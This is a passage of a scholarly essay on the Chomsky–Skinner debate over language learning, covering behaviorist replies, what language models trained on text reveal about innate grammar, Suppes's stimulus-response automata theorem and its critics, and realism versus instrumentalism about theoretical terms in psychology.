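Chomsky's argument about learning is strongest against the claim that parents must shape a child's speech with careful reinforcement. He observed that the young children of immigrants often learn a language, including its accent, from other children in the street, while their highly motivated parents struggle with it. He also cited latent learning in rats, and monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* mentions that critics have also argued that parents do not consistently correct their children's grammar, and that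 children often ignore them when they do. It accepts that Skinner overstated his case, but objects to textbooks that treat the debate as settled in Chomsky's favor.

The weaker part of Chomsky's argument is the claim that children master a very complex grammar so quickly that people must be "somehow specially designed to do this." He gave no estimate of how much language a child hears or how much a learner would need. Elsewhere in the review he was more careful, writing that the child's abilities might be largely innate or might develop through "some sort of learning" or as the nervous system matures.

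Chomsky and his followers later developed this into a more specific argument, often illustrated with questions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would instead say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children rarely make this mistake. Chomsky argued that they also hear few of the questions that would show them it is a mistake, so they must be innately inclined toward rules about phrases rather than rules about which word comes first.

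### The behaviorist replies

Skinner did not answer the review. He recalls, in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, that he read half a dozen pages of the typescript, decided that it missed the point of his book and stopped. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale wrote the most thorough reply. The journal that had published the review rejected the reply, and a behaviorist journal published it in 1970. Palmer reports that people outside the field almost never cite MacCorquodale's reply.

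MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's book was an untested hypothesis, but this does not make it wrong. Scientists, including astronomers, routinely use laws found under controlled conditions to interpret events they cannot control. He thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of behavior hold outside the laboratory until someone finds otherwise.

He also denied that Skinner's terms merely paraphrase everyday ones. An example from Palmer makes this reply easier to assess. If laughter reinforces telling a joke, a person whose joke has just gone well should be more likely to tell it again. Yet people do not immediately repeat the joke to the same listeners. Palmer answers that the situation has changed because these listeners have now heard the joke. The effect of the laughter should appear when the person next meets people who have not heard it. An observer could check this, so the claim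 is neither false nor empty, and Chomsky's dilemma does not apply to every case. It still applies to the painting, where nobody can say in advance which property will evoke which remark.

MacCorquodale also complained that Chomsky treated each of Skinner's causes as if it were supposed to work alone. He said that Skinner insisted throughout the book that many causes act at once, and that the review never mentions this. MacCorquodale was right that a friend's presence can make a speaker more likely to say the friend's name in some circumstances, even if it does not in most. But the theory becomes harder to test when it has more causes and no way to measure them separately.

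MacCorquodale rejected the argument that predicting speech requires knowledge of the speaker's internal structure. He replied, much as Skinner had about hunger, that a psychologist can skip the inner step and directly study how speech depends on the speaker's past and present circumstances. Chomsky had already agreed that everyone who studies the causes of behavior is looking for a function from the history of inputs to the present response. He thought the disagreement was about how complicated that function is. MacCorquodale's plan is sensible if the function is simple, but if it is as complicated as grammar suggests, a psychologist may have no practical way to state it without describing the speaker's internal structure.

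MacCorquodale also accused Chomsky of attacking views Skinner did not hold. About six pages of the review criticize the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger. Chomsky notes there that Skinner rejects this theory, so he did not strictly misreport Skinner, but those pages are then no argument against *Verbal Behavior*. In a 1967 preface, Chomsky said he had meant to criticize behaviorist ideas about higher mental processes in general. Palmer finds this hard to believe, because Chomsky did not say so in the review. Palmer is right that evidence against one behaviorist's theory does not count against another's. But the arguments about new sentences and about children do not depend on drive reduction, and the replies answer them less fully.

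Chomsky replied to MacCorquodale only in a footnote, which Palmer reprints. In it, he wrote that MacCorquodale had shown how to interpret Skinner's claims so that they are empty, which had been Chomsky's own point.

In an interview with Virués-Ortega (2006), *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later*, Chomsky still held that behavior is only evidence about the capacities a scientist wants to understand. Therapists nevertheless use Skinner's behaviorist approach successfully to teach speech to children with autism. This shows that reinforcement can help someone learn to speak, but not that most children learn that way.

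### What language models learn from

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes a passage in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and after each one gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The error for a single token is

error = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word is "are." A model that gave "are" a probability of 0.6 has an error of about 0.7. One that gave it 0.1 has an error of about 3.3. To keep the error low over many such sentences, a model has to make the verb depend on "keys" and not on "cabinet," which is closer.

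Nobody writes rules of grammar into language models, yet large ones rarely make grammatical mistakes in English, even in sentences that are not in their training text. This is impressive evidence for what a system can learn from experience, but it is less clearly a success for Skinner. Reinforcement follows something the learner has done, whereas training on text supplies the correct next word at every step, whatever the model would have produced. That is closer to Guthrie's view that things become connected by occurring together. Developers often use rewards later to make a model more helpful, but by then it already writes grammatical sentences.

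David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose work in the 1980s made neural networks popular in psychology, rejected the comparison with behaviorism entirely. Palmer quotes them calling their models "strongly committed to the study of representations and process," and thinks the resemblance to behaviorism embarrassed them.

### Three readings of the models' success

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi thinks language models vindicate learning from experience. In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2024), he argues that they refute it because they acquire grammar from text without the innate grammatical principles that Chomsky and his followers considered necessary.

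Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull had taken the opposite view in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an essay in the *New York Times*. They think we can learn little about human language from the models, because a child learns from a small amount of data and a model needs an enormous amount. They also claim that languages no human could acquire are as easy for the models to learn as languages people speak. If so, the models must learn differently from humans.

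Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald disagree with both sides in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They treat the models as working examples of how a learner could acquire grammar gradually from use, which weakens the case for building grammar into the learner. But they still think theories of linguistic structure are necessary.

Chomsky and his co-authors are right about the amount of data commercial models use. Researchers commonly estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. At the estimated rate, a child would need over a million years to hear that many.

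This does not show that the models need so much text to learn grammar, since companies also want them to know facts and write programs. The BabyLM Challenge tests what a network can learn from at most 100 million words. One of its tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps," and counts how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the first competition, in 2023, the winning model did so for about 85 percent of pairs. Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, did about equally well, and individual people had scored about 89 percent when the test was developed.

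The winning model had gone through its training text hundreds of times, which is not much like how a child learns language, and the organizers of the 2025 competition limited entrants to ten passes. The text also differs from what a child hears, since much of it comes from writing and all of it is already divided into words. But a child has the advantage of seeing what people are talking about.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) report a less favorable result in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*. They trained networks on transcripts of adults talking to children, less than 10 million words in all, and tested them on questions like the one about the swimming dog. The networks predicted the text well, but they formed questions more as if they had learned the wrong rule, based on word order, than the right one, based on phrases. In *Learning Syntax without Planting Trees*, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues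 (2025) found a preference for rules about phrases in networks that learned small artificial languages by predicting every word. Whether a network finds the right rule seems to depend on its training text and on what it has to predict.

We learn more about innateness when a network succeeds in such an experiment than when it fails. If any learner without built-in grammar can learn a rule from the language a child hears, then that language contains enough evidence for the rule. If a network fails, the child may have innate grammar, or may be a better general learner.

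### Languages that people do not speak

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered 100 million words of English in several ways and trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch on each version. In some versions, they shuffled the words of every sentence. In another, they replaced a verb's ending with a marker four words after the verb. No known language has a rule that requires counting words like this. The models learned ordinary English best. Shuffling made the text much harder to predict, while the counting rule had a smaller effect.

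Tim Hunter (2025) objected that the version of English used for comparison placed the marker directly after the verb, so the models may have preferred it because the marker was closer to the verb. A fairer comparison would use a natural rule that also places the marker away from the verb, for example at the end of a phrase.

Two studies from 2025 extended the method to more languages and reached different results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and on impossible versions of them. GPT-2 mostly learned the real languages better, but it learned some impossible ones more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible version equally easily.

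Random shuffling clearly makes a language harder for these models to learn, so they do not learn every language equally easily. Chomsky and his co-authors may be largely right about subtler alterations. The evidence about people is also limited. Nobody has raised a child on an impossible language, so researchers mostly call a language impossible because no known human language works that way.

### Learned grammar and internal structure

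If Piantadosi is right that a learner can acquire grammar entirely from experience, that would count against Chomsky's claim about innate structure. But it would not show that behaviorists were right to leave internal structure out of their explanations, because explaining a learner's behavior may still require describing what it knows, however it acquired that knowledge.

Whether a behavior is innate and whether it depends on a representation are separate questions. A nestling thrush gapes toward the part of an object that corresponds to its parent's head. Chomsky cited this response as one that matures without learning, but a fixed connection between a complicated stimulus and a movement might be enough to produce it, without any representation. Tolman's rats, by contrast, were thought to have represented their surroundings with maps learned entirely from experience.

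A small language model makes the same point with one of Chomsky's own examples. In 1957 he contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," which is grammatical but makes no sense, with the same words in reverse order. He assumed that nobody had ever said either one. A model that only counts how often one word follows another would give both a probability of zero, because it has never seen "green ideas" or "ideas green." In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a model that also had 16 hidden classes of words:

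P(next word | word) = Σ P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

The sum is over the 16 classes. The model learned these classes from newspaper text, without Pereira specifying which words belonged together, because they made the text easier to predict. It could then estimate the probability of a word pair it had never seen from what it had learned about other words in the same classes. It assigned the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Nothing about English was built in, but the model could not have distinguished the two sentences without some intermediate variable, such as these classes, between one word and the next.

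Large language models also seem to learn grammatical structure without being taught it. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) used a *probe*, a small model trained to read a property of the input from a network's activations. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In the earlier example, "keys" is closer to "are" in this tree than "cabinet" is. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe to measure distances between activations so that they matched distances in the tree. With the model BERT, the probe recovered 82.5 percent of the links, whereas linking every word to its neighbor recovers 48.9 percent.

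Such a result shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald (2025) therefore changed activations while models were processing sentences. They studied constructions in which a word near the beginning belongs with a later gap, as "what" belongs with the gap after "chase" in "What did the dog chase?" Parts of the activations that affected the models' predictions in one construction often had similar effects in others, including relative clauses like "the ball that the dog chased." This is some evidence that the models use a shared structure rather than having learned each type of sentence separately.

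MacCorquodale could still reply that a language model's training and input determine the probabilities it gives to the next word, so an account of both is complete. This is true in principle, but nobody knows how to get from a trillion words of training text to those probabilities for a particular new sentence except by training and running a model, which means computing the internal states he hoped to do without.

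## Could stimulus-response theory be rescued by adding hidden states?

Stimulus-response theorists could also answer Chomsky by letting the learner carry something over from one moment to the next and treating it as part of the next stimulus. This would allow a person's next word to depend on more than the last thing they heard. In 1969 Suppes proved that a learner of this kind can learn to match any of a large class of machines. His critics asked whether this saved the theory or gave up what had made it distinctive.

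### Keeping track of odd and even

The machines are *finite automata*, which have a fixed number of internal states and receive one symbol at a time. The current state and the new symbol determine the next state. For example, an automaton can receive 0s and 1s and output, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Given 1, 0, 1, 1, it should output odd, odd, even, odd.

A table with one response for each symbol cannot do this, because the first 1 requires the answer "odd" and the second requires "even." A table with four entries can, if the device's previous response counts as part of the stimulus:

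| Previous response | Current symbol | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| odd | 1 | even |

The device starts as if it had just answered "even." These entries are enough for a sequence of any length, so a learner that acquires them from five-symbol sequences will also answer correctly on sequences of five thousand symbols. A strict behaviorist has no reason to object to the table, because anyone can observe the symbols and the answers.

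Now suppose the device stays silent until the sequence ends and then answers. Its previous response is silence whether the count is odd or even, so the table no longer works. A behaviorist could replace the previous response with all the inputs so far. But a table with an entry for every sequence of up to 20 symbols would have about two million entries, and it still wouldn't cover a sequence of 21.

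The other option is to posit a covert response. Perhaps the device makes a silent "odd" or "even" response, much as Hull's rats were supposed to chew faintly before they reached the food. People may do something like this. But the device's silent "odd" or "even" carries information about the number of 1s, and the device uses it for that reason, so it is a representation even if the theorist calls it a response.

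### Dependencies inside dependencies

Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett argued in *A Formal Limitation of Associationism* (1968) that theories of association cannot capture some structures because they allow links only between elements that appear in behavior, such as words or movements. For example, in "The rat that the cats chase is hungry," the dependency between "cats" and "chase" sits inside the one between "rat" and "is."

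Strings of letters followed by their mirror image, such as abba or aabbaa, have the same nested structure. Starting with aa or bb and repeatedly adding either an a to both ends or a b to both ends produces all of them. This rule applies to a category, strings that are already mirror images, so a theory that allows links only between letters cannot express it.

Hidden states help, but no fixed number of them is enough to handle mirror-image strings of every length. After reading the first half of such a string, an automaton must be in a different state for each possible first half, because each one requires a different second half. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 2ⁿ possible first halves of length n, so halves of ten letters require 1,024 states.

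People have limits too, and few could follow "The cheese that the rat that the cats that the dog hates chase eats is old" on first hearing, so an automaton with enough states could match what people can do. But it would have to handle each depth of nesting separately, while the rule covers every depth.

Suppes dismissed the argument by Bever, Fodor and Garrett as "a melange of confusions from end to end," but did not identify any of the confusions. The argument seems to work against theories that accept the restriction to observable elements. A theorist can avoid it by positing covert elements, but must then give up the restriction.

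### What Suppes proved

Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, kept to observable elements by treating the automaton's states as the learner's responses. He first showed why linking single stimuli to responses fails. In the odd-even task, the correct response to a 1 keeps changing, so the link from 1 never settles. His learner instead links *patterns* to responses. Each pattern consists of the previous response and the current stimulus, and the four rows of the table are the patterns for that task.

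On each trial, one stimulus appears. If the learner has already linked the stimulus to a response, it makes that response. Otherwise, it guesses. The experimenter then indicates the correct response, and the learner links the stimulus to that response with a fixed probability c.

According to the theorem, for any connected finite automaton, some stimulus-response model becomes isomorphic to it in the limit. An automaton is *connected* if every other state can be reached from the starting state by some sequence of symbols. *Isomorphic* means that the learner's responses correspond one to one with the automaton's states, and its stimuli with the automaton's symbols, so that the two have the same table. *In the limit* means that the probability that the learner has acquired the whole table approaches 1 as the trials continue.

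The proof relies on several assumptions about the training:

- The learner begins with no links.
- Reinforcement always indicates the response that the automaton's table gives for the current pattern.
- A special start-up stimulus always calls for the starting response.
- Every stimulus has some chance of appearing on every trial.
- An untrained learner has some chance of guessing each response.

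Under these assumptions, the learner never forms a wrong link or loses a correct one. In each block of a limited number of trials, any pattern it has not yet learned has at least some fixed chance, ε > 0, of coming up and being learned. The chance that the pattern is still unlearned after k blocks is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows.

Suppes suggested testing the idea on a rat in a maze with a black or white card at each junction. A black card means "turn the same way as last time," and a white card means "turn the other way." This is the odd-even task with turns in place of answers. His colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn it, but Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons to behave like two-state automata, with errors on well under 1 percent of responses. However, the experimenters gave the pigeons an external cue to their previous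 response, so the pigeons had little need to remember it.

The assumption about reinforcement limits what the theorem shows about learning. The experimenter needs the automaton's complete table to decide what to reinforce, and the learner then copies that table one row at a time. Parents don't teach English this way, which would require them to know the internal states of a speaker's grammar and correct the child's state after every word.

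### How many links would a learner need?

Suppes also applied the theorem to plans. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had criticized stimulus-response theory and proposed to explain purposeful action with units called TOTEs ("test-operate-test-exit"). For example, a carpenter checks whether a nail is flush with the wood, hits it, checks again and stops when it is flush. TOTEs can contain other TOTEs, forming a hierarchy. Since a finite automaton can represent any such hierarchy, Suppes concluded that some stimulus-response learner could acquire it.

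The computer scientist Michael Arbib objected that there would not be enough time. A hierarchy with eight components, each with four states, has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations of states, and the learner needs a link for each combination with each stimulus. If every pattern comes up equally often, the average number of trials needed to learn n patterns is

trials = (n / c) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

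where c is again the chance that one reinforcement forms the link. The table gives rough values for three tasks.

| Task | Patterns | Trials if c = 1 | Trials if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 4 | 8 | 83 |
| Adding two numbers, column by column | 200 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Eight-part hierarchy with two stimuli | 131,072 | 1.6 million | 16 million |

Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, replied that nobody had proved that any real cognitive task needs so many states, and he called the claim "negative dogma." A hundred coin flips have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, but anyone can flip a coin a hundred times and produce one of them. He expected that people, likewise, use only a tiny fraction of their possible states. Column addition needs only two states, one for carrying a 1 and one for carrying nothing.

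These replies are reasonable, but Suppes also mentioned that a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program, needs only seven states. That example is misleading because the count of states leaves out the unlimited tape the machine computes on. Suppes did agree that a learner would run out of time if it had to form too many links individually.

In a later postscript, Arbib said he was "charmed" by how far stimulus-response theorists would go to avoid positing internal states. For an automaton with p states and m symbols, they accepted p·2^((m+1)p) states of conditioning. This formula gives 128 states for the odd-even device, though Suppes had reduced the number to 64 by treating the start-up stimulus as a single pattern.

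The joke is good, but the stronger objection is that the learner has to form every link separately. In this model, a pupil who has learned to add 7 and 5 with nothing carried has learned nothing about adding 7 and 5 with a carried 1. The number of states is a smaller problem, because most of them are just different stages of learning, and the learner has only five links to form, one for each row of the table and one for the start-up stimulus.

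### The carried 1

Addition also shows why a theorist cannot always treat states as overt responses. In the ones column of 47 + 15, a pupil writes 2 and carries 1. In 41 + 11, the pupil also writes 2 but carries nothing, so the written digit does not reveal the state. Suppes's adding automaton has one rule for the next state and another for the digit. He pointed out that pupils can say the carried number aloud, and that most teachers make them do so at first. But the state is covert once pupils add silently.

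*Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* (Nelson, 1975) generalized this problem. The philosopher R. J. Nelson had earlier argued in *Behaviorism Is False* (1969) that describing how some automata behave requires referring to their internal states. A review of the 1975 article explains how this could be true despite Suppes's theorem. Suppes's automata were *acceptors*, which start in a known state and accept or reject strings. Nelson was concerned with *transducers*, which have a separate rule for their output and may start in any state.

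Nelson added that even if we know all the rules of an automaton, we may be unable to predict its behavior without its complete history or some indirect evidence of its present state. For example, someone who knows the silent odd-even device's four-row table but starts watching halfway through a sequence cannot predict its final output.

Suppes replied in 1975 that there was "no real issue between us." He accepted internal responses and agreed that he had been too quick to identify states with outputs. His own theories had relied on unobservable stimuli and conditioning since the late 1950s. This answers the charge that stimulus-response theory has no room for anything hidden, but it also means its defenders could no longer object to cognitive theories just for positing things nobody can see.

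Suppes thought the main limitation of his theorem was that the experimenter indicates the correct response at every step. He and his former student William Rottmayer therefore studied a learner that makes a series of covert responses, gives one overt answer and finds out only whether that answer was right. A right answer may link each new pattern in the series to the covert response that followed it, while a wrong answer may remove existing links.

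This learner can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose it receives 1, 1 and covertly responds "even" both times. Both steps are wrong, because a 1 should change "even" to "odd." But the sequence has an even number of 1s, so the final answer is right, and the learner may link "even, 1" to "even." It can lose this link only after a sequence in which the error makes the final answer wrong.

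With this weaker feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the learner eventually gives the same answers as the automaton. The learner may go through different internal steps. Suppes thought it made no difference to the theory whether we call the covert steps responses or internal states.

Some behaviorists still prefer to call hidden states "responses." Epstein (2009) argues in *Why Private Events Are Associative* that every response, covert or overt, also acts as a stimulus for later responses, and that all behavior is therefore "necessarily associative in some sense." If "associative" applies to all behavior, it no longer distinguishes one theory of behavior from another.

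### What a proof of possibility leaves out

Suppes, in *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory* (1989), went further and proved that a related learner can eventually acquire any function a computer can compute. This refutes the claim that stimulus-response theory cannot account for language even in principle. But a framework that can express any behavior does not explain why children acquire one rule for forming questions rather than another, because it could accommodate either. An explanation has to specify which structure the child learns, from what experience and how quickly.

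Suppes had recognized much of this in 1975. He compared his results to the theory of computable functions, which leaves most practical questions about computers unanswered. He thought a useful theory of learning should predict roughly when a learner will make its last mistake. He later applied the same standard to Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover's proof that a learner could eventually acquire certain grammars. Suppes complained that they had not addressed how long this would take, and that at one sentence a minute it might take several hundred years.

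His own model of addition shows what a more specific theory can do. Suppose a pupil writes a wrong digit with probability w, forgets a carried 1 with probability f and carries a 1 by mistake with probability a. For a problem with D columns and C carries, Suppes calculated the chance of a correct answer as approximately

P(correct) = (1 − w)^D × (1 − f)^C × (1 − a)^(D − C − 1)

If w is 0.02, f is 0.10 and a is 0.01, the pupil should get 42 + 15 right about 95 percent of the time and 47 + 15 about 86 percent. The model also predicts which digits will be wrong, so pupils' answers can be evidence against it. Here the hidden state helps explain the errors because Suppes specified what it stands for and how it affects the next digit.

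Neural network theorists have similar proofs of possibility, called *universal approximation* results. In 1989 George Cybenko proved one version, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another. Roughly, for any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one layer of units between input and output approximates the function to within that margin throughout the range. These results do not establish whether training will find such a network, or what the network will do outside the range. Suppes's theorem is stronger in one way, because it covers learning as well as existence, but his learner needs a teacher who already has the answer.

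A version of the odd-even task shows how badly training can fail even when a solution exists. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks to report whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string was odd, without indicating which positions counted. The networks were large enough to compute the answer, but with strings of about 30 symbols, they did no better than guessing after training. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua later proved that a network can learn this kind of task efficiently if training also supplies the correct answers for parts of the string. Suppes's experimenter gave similar help by indicating the correct response at every step.

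## Were the new representations real or only useful?

Suppes thought it made no difference whether we call a learner's hidden steps responses or internal states, but this doesn't settle whether the steps actually happen. A theorist may include a hidden step to describe something the brain does, or only to make the predictions easier to calculate. *Realism* is the view that the unobserved things in a successful theory exist, while *instrumentalism* is the view that they are only tools for prediction. Psychologists were already having this argument about habits and expectations in the 1940s.

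### Resistance and electrons

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished two kinds of concept that psychologists use for what they cannot observe. An *intervening variable* only summarizes relations among observed quantities, while a *hypothetical construct* refers to an unobserved thing or process that the theorist claims exists.

Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. A resistance of 6 ohms means that 12 volts will drive 2 amperes through a wire, 24 volts will drive 4 amperes, and so on, so anyone who accepts those measurements has already accepted that the wire has that resistance. An electron is a hypothetical construct, because a claim about electrons goes beyond the measurements that support it.

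Hull's theory contains both kinds. In his 1943 version, habit strength was the product of four factors, one each for the size of the reward, its delay, the timing of the stimulus and the number of reinforced trials. Hull named only the product, but he could also have named the last factor ("cumulative reinforcement," say) or multiplied the factors in other combinations. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables that he could have defined this way. All of them give the same predictions, so a theorist can choose between them only by convenience.

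Hull claimed that faint chewing movements guided his rats, with muscles really moving and sending sensations back to the brain. Even if his equations predicted every turn correctly, a physiologist might find that the rats' jaws were motionless. This part of the theory would then be false, although every law about behavior was true. Physics has the same asymmetry. A physicist who assumes that a gas consists of small colliding particles can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but the law does not imply that the particles exist.

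A critic can reject an intervening variable only by denying the observed relations it summarizes, whereas a hypothetical construct can turn out not to exist. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that hypothetical constructs must therefore meet a stricter standard, which includes consistency with findings in neighboring sciences. They warned that theorists often slip from one kind to the other without saying so. Freud's followers could introduce "libido" as a name for a person's sexual needs and later explain symptoms by its flowing and getting dammed up, although the brain has no channels for it to flow through. Hull's equations similarly defined inhibition only by how much reaction potential it cancels, but in the accompanying text he described it as a substance that the blood washes out of the muscles.

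Even an intervening variable can involve a risky claim if several measurements define it, because the measurements might disagree. Electric current can be measured by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and the agreement between the two methods is a discovery rather than a matter of definition. Hull inferred reaction potential from the speed of a response, its probability and how long it persists without food. If these three measures do not rise and fall together, no single quantity can be called reaction potential. In 2003, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden went further, arguing that the statistical models behind psychological tests, which explain many answers by one hidden variable, make consistent sense only if the variable exists. They added that a variable can account for differences between people without being a cause inside each person.

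Representations are hypothetical constructs, because a record of successful turns does not guarantee that anything inside the rat represents the food's location.

### What did Tolman mean by a map?

Tolman introduced the term "intervening variable," and MacCorquodale and Meehl judged that he used almost no hypothetical constructs. They did point out that he had borrowed one of Hull's chewing diagrams as an example of intervening variables, although it did not fit his own definition. Their article appeared in the same 1948 volume of *Psychological Review* as Tolman's article on cognitive maps.

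Two years earlier, Tolman had tried to define expectation by behavior alone. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, the original report on the maze with radiating paths, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish admitted that earlier statements of his theory had been "rough and vague" and offered a more exact one. To say that a hungry rat expects food at a certain place means that, if the path it has learned to the food is blocked and it can choose among others, it will run down the one pointing directly there.

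None of the rats in Gentry's repetition of the experiment took the direct path, so by this definition they did not expect food where it had been. A realist could say that they did expect it there but misjudged the direction. The definition rules this out because it equates a rat's expectation with its behavior.

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel used the same definition to illustrate a logical problem that Rudolf Carnap had found. In standard logic, an "if…then" sentence is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the definition, read literally, implies that every rat nobody has tested expects food everywhere. Carnap's solution was to apply the definition only to tested rats, which leaves open what the others expect. A realist does not have this problem, because an untested rat's brain is also in some state.

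Most psychologists and philosophers now think that Tolman became a realist about maps in 1948. Delmore argues that he remained an instrumentalist and used the map as a metaphor for the causes of behavior, or sometimes as a literal diagram of them. Part of the evidence is a 1949 drawing that Tolman labeled "Cognitive Map." It shows a person who wants sex but is held back by punishment, and whose frustration turns into aggression against an outside group because this brings social approval. The drawing doesn't show anyone navigating a physical space. Tolman also first presented the 1948 article as a popular lecture at Berkeley and ended it by discussing war, prejudice and child-rearing, which would be an unusual way to introduce a new theory of how rats store the layout of a maze.

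After studying Tolman's writings on method and his philosophical background, Amundson (1983) concluded in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable* that Tolman had instead been a realist all along, and that behaviorists and their opponents had both misunderstood what he meant by an intervening variable. David Carroll's 2017 biography also describes Tolman as a realist by the time of the 1948 article.

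Delmore is persuasive about the later Tolman, but the 1948 remark about a map in the rat's brain is harder to read that way. Delmore replies that "field map," the phrase Tolman used there, was his term for drawings like the one from 1949, but a psychologist's drawing cannot form in a rat's brain. Tolman may have changed his mind, or he may never have needed to decide, because his predictions about mazes did not depend on the answer. *Ambivalent Tolman*, a preprint on his influence in philosophy, attributes his reputation as a forerunner of cognitive psychology to later readers who interpreted his intervening variables as representations.

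### Could psychology do without theoretical terms?

In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) wanted to avoid hypothetical constructs altogether. He objected to explaining behavior by events at another level, whether in the neurons, in the mind or in an imaginary system he called the "Conceptual Nervous System," though he accepted equations that summarize data in as few terms as possible. If we say that a rat turns left because it expects food, we have to explain the expectation, which is probably harder than explaining the turn. He also thought that experiments designed to test theories were mostly wasted, since most theories are eventually overthrown.

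Skinner offered some of his own experiments as an alternative to explanations based on inner processes. In one, pigeons faced three keys and got food for pecking the side key that matched the color of the middle one. When all three keys lit up at once, the pigeons ignored the colors and were right half the time. Skinner then lit only the middle key and made the pigeon peck it to turn on the other two. All ten pigeons he tested this way learned to match. He had found the condition that mattered, getting the bird to look at the middle key, without proposing any inner process of comparison.

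Skinner's description of how pigeons match colors is a good example of what his method could do, but he also mentioned that a trained pigeon might match a color it had never seen, and that nobody had studied this. A psychologist who suspected that the pigeon had learned the relation "same" would naturally test this next. In 1961 William Cumming and Robert Berryman replaced one of the training colors with yellow, and their pigeons matched it no better than chance. In 1988 Anthony Wright and colleagues found that pigeons trained with 152 pictures could match new pictures, while pigeons trained with only two could not. Skinner's description fits the 1961 results well, but the difference between the two groups in 1988 is harder to describe without asking what each group had learned about sameness.

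Hempel turned the general argument into a dilemma. If theoretical terms serve their purpose, they connect observations with other observations, and we could state those connections directly and drop the terms. If the terms don't serve their purpose, we don't need them either. Hempel noted that even Hull had asked why anyone should "use several equations where one would do."

Hempel's simplest example was floating. "Wood floats and iron sinks" is a poor law, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. Specific gravity, which he defined as weight divided by volume, gives a better law: a solid body floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball that weighs 4 kilograms and takes up 5 liters has a specific gravity of 0.8, so it floats on water, which has a specific gravity of 1. But the term only makes the law shorter, since replacing it with "weight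 divided by volume" doesn't change the law's meaning.

Electrons and cognitive maps have no such definition. For them, the dilemma relies on a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953. Suppose we divide a theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, and a computer can check whether any given sentence is one of its axioms. Craig proved that there is another theory with exactly the same observational consequences that uses only observational terms, and whose axioms a computer can also check.

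He built the second theory from the original theory's conclusions that mention only observable things. A computer can list these as O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on by working through every possible proof in the original theory. The new axioms are "O₁," "O₂ and O₂," "O₃ and O₃ and O₃," and so on forever. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, the computer counts its repetitions. If there are 50, it works through the original theory's proofs until it reaches the fiftieth observational conclusion, then checks whether the repeated statement matches it.

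Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022), a popular account of the dilemma, describes the theorem as a logical equivalence between a theory and a statement about observations. This is too strong, because the theory of gases implies that gases consist of particles, while Craig's substitute for it does not mention particles.

The substitute would also be useless to a scientist. It normally has infinitely many axioms, and the only general way to produce them is to derive them from the theory they are meant to replace. The theorem shows that we could discard the theoretical terms after using the theory to derive its observable consequences, but not that we could have found those consequences without them.

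Hempel illustrated a further reply with white phosphorus. Suppose a chemical theory states only that all white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at 30°C. A chemist who finds a substance with the first three properties will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and so expect it to catch fire at 30°C. But the theory does not strictly imply this, because some other substance might have the first three properties. Craig's method keeps only strict implications, so the substitute loses the link between the smell and the fire that the term "white phosphorus" provided.

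Philosophers disagreed for years about whether this reply works. A critic can say that the chemist could have learned directly that substances with the first three properties usually burn. But someone would have to test a few of them first, while the theory gives a reason to expect them to burn before anyone has tested them. Hempel later became dissatisfied with the picture of theories behind his essay, in which scientists use special rules to connect a formal system to observations. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him calling it "misleading."

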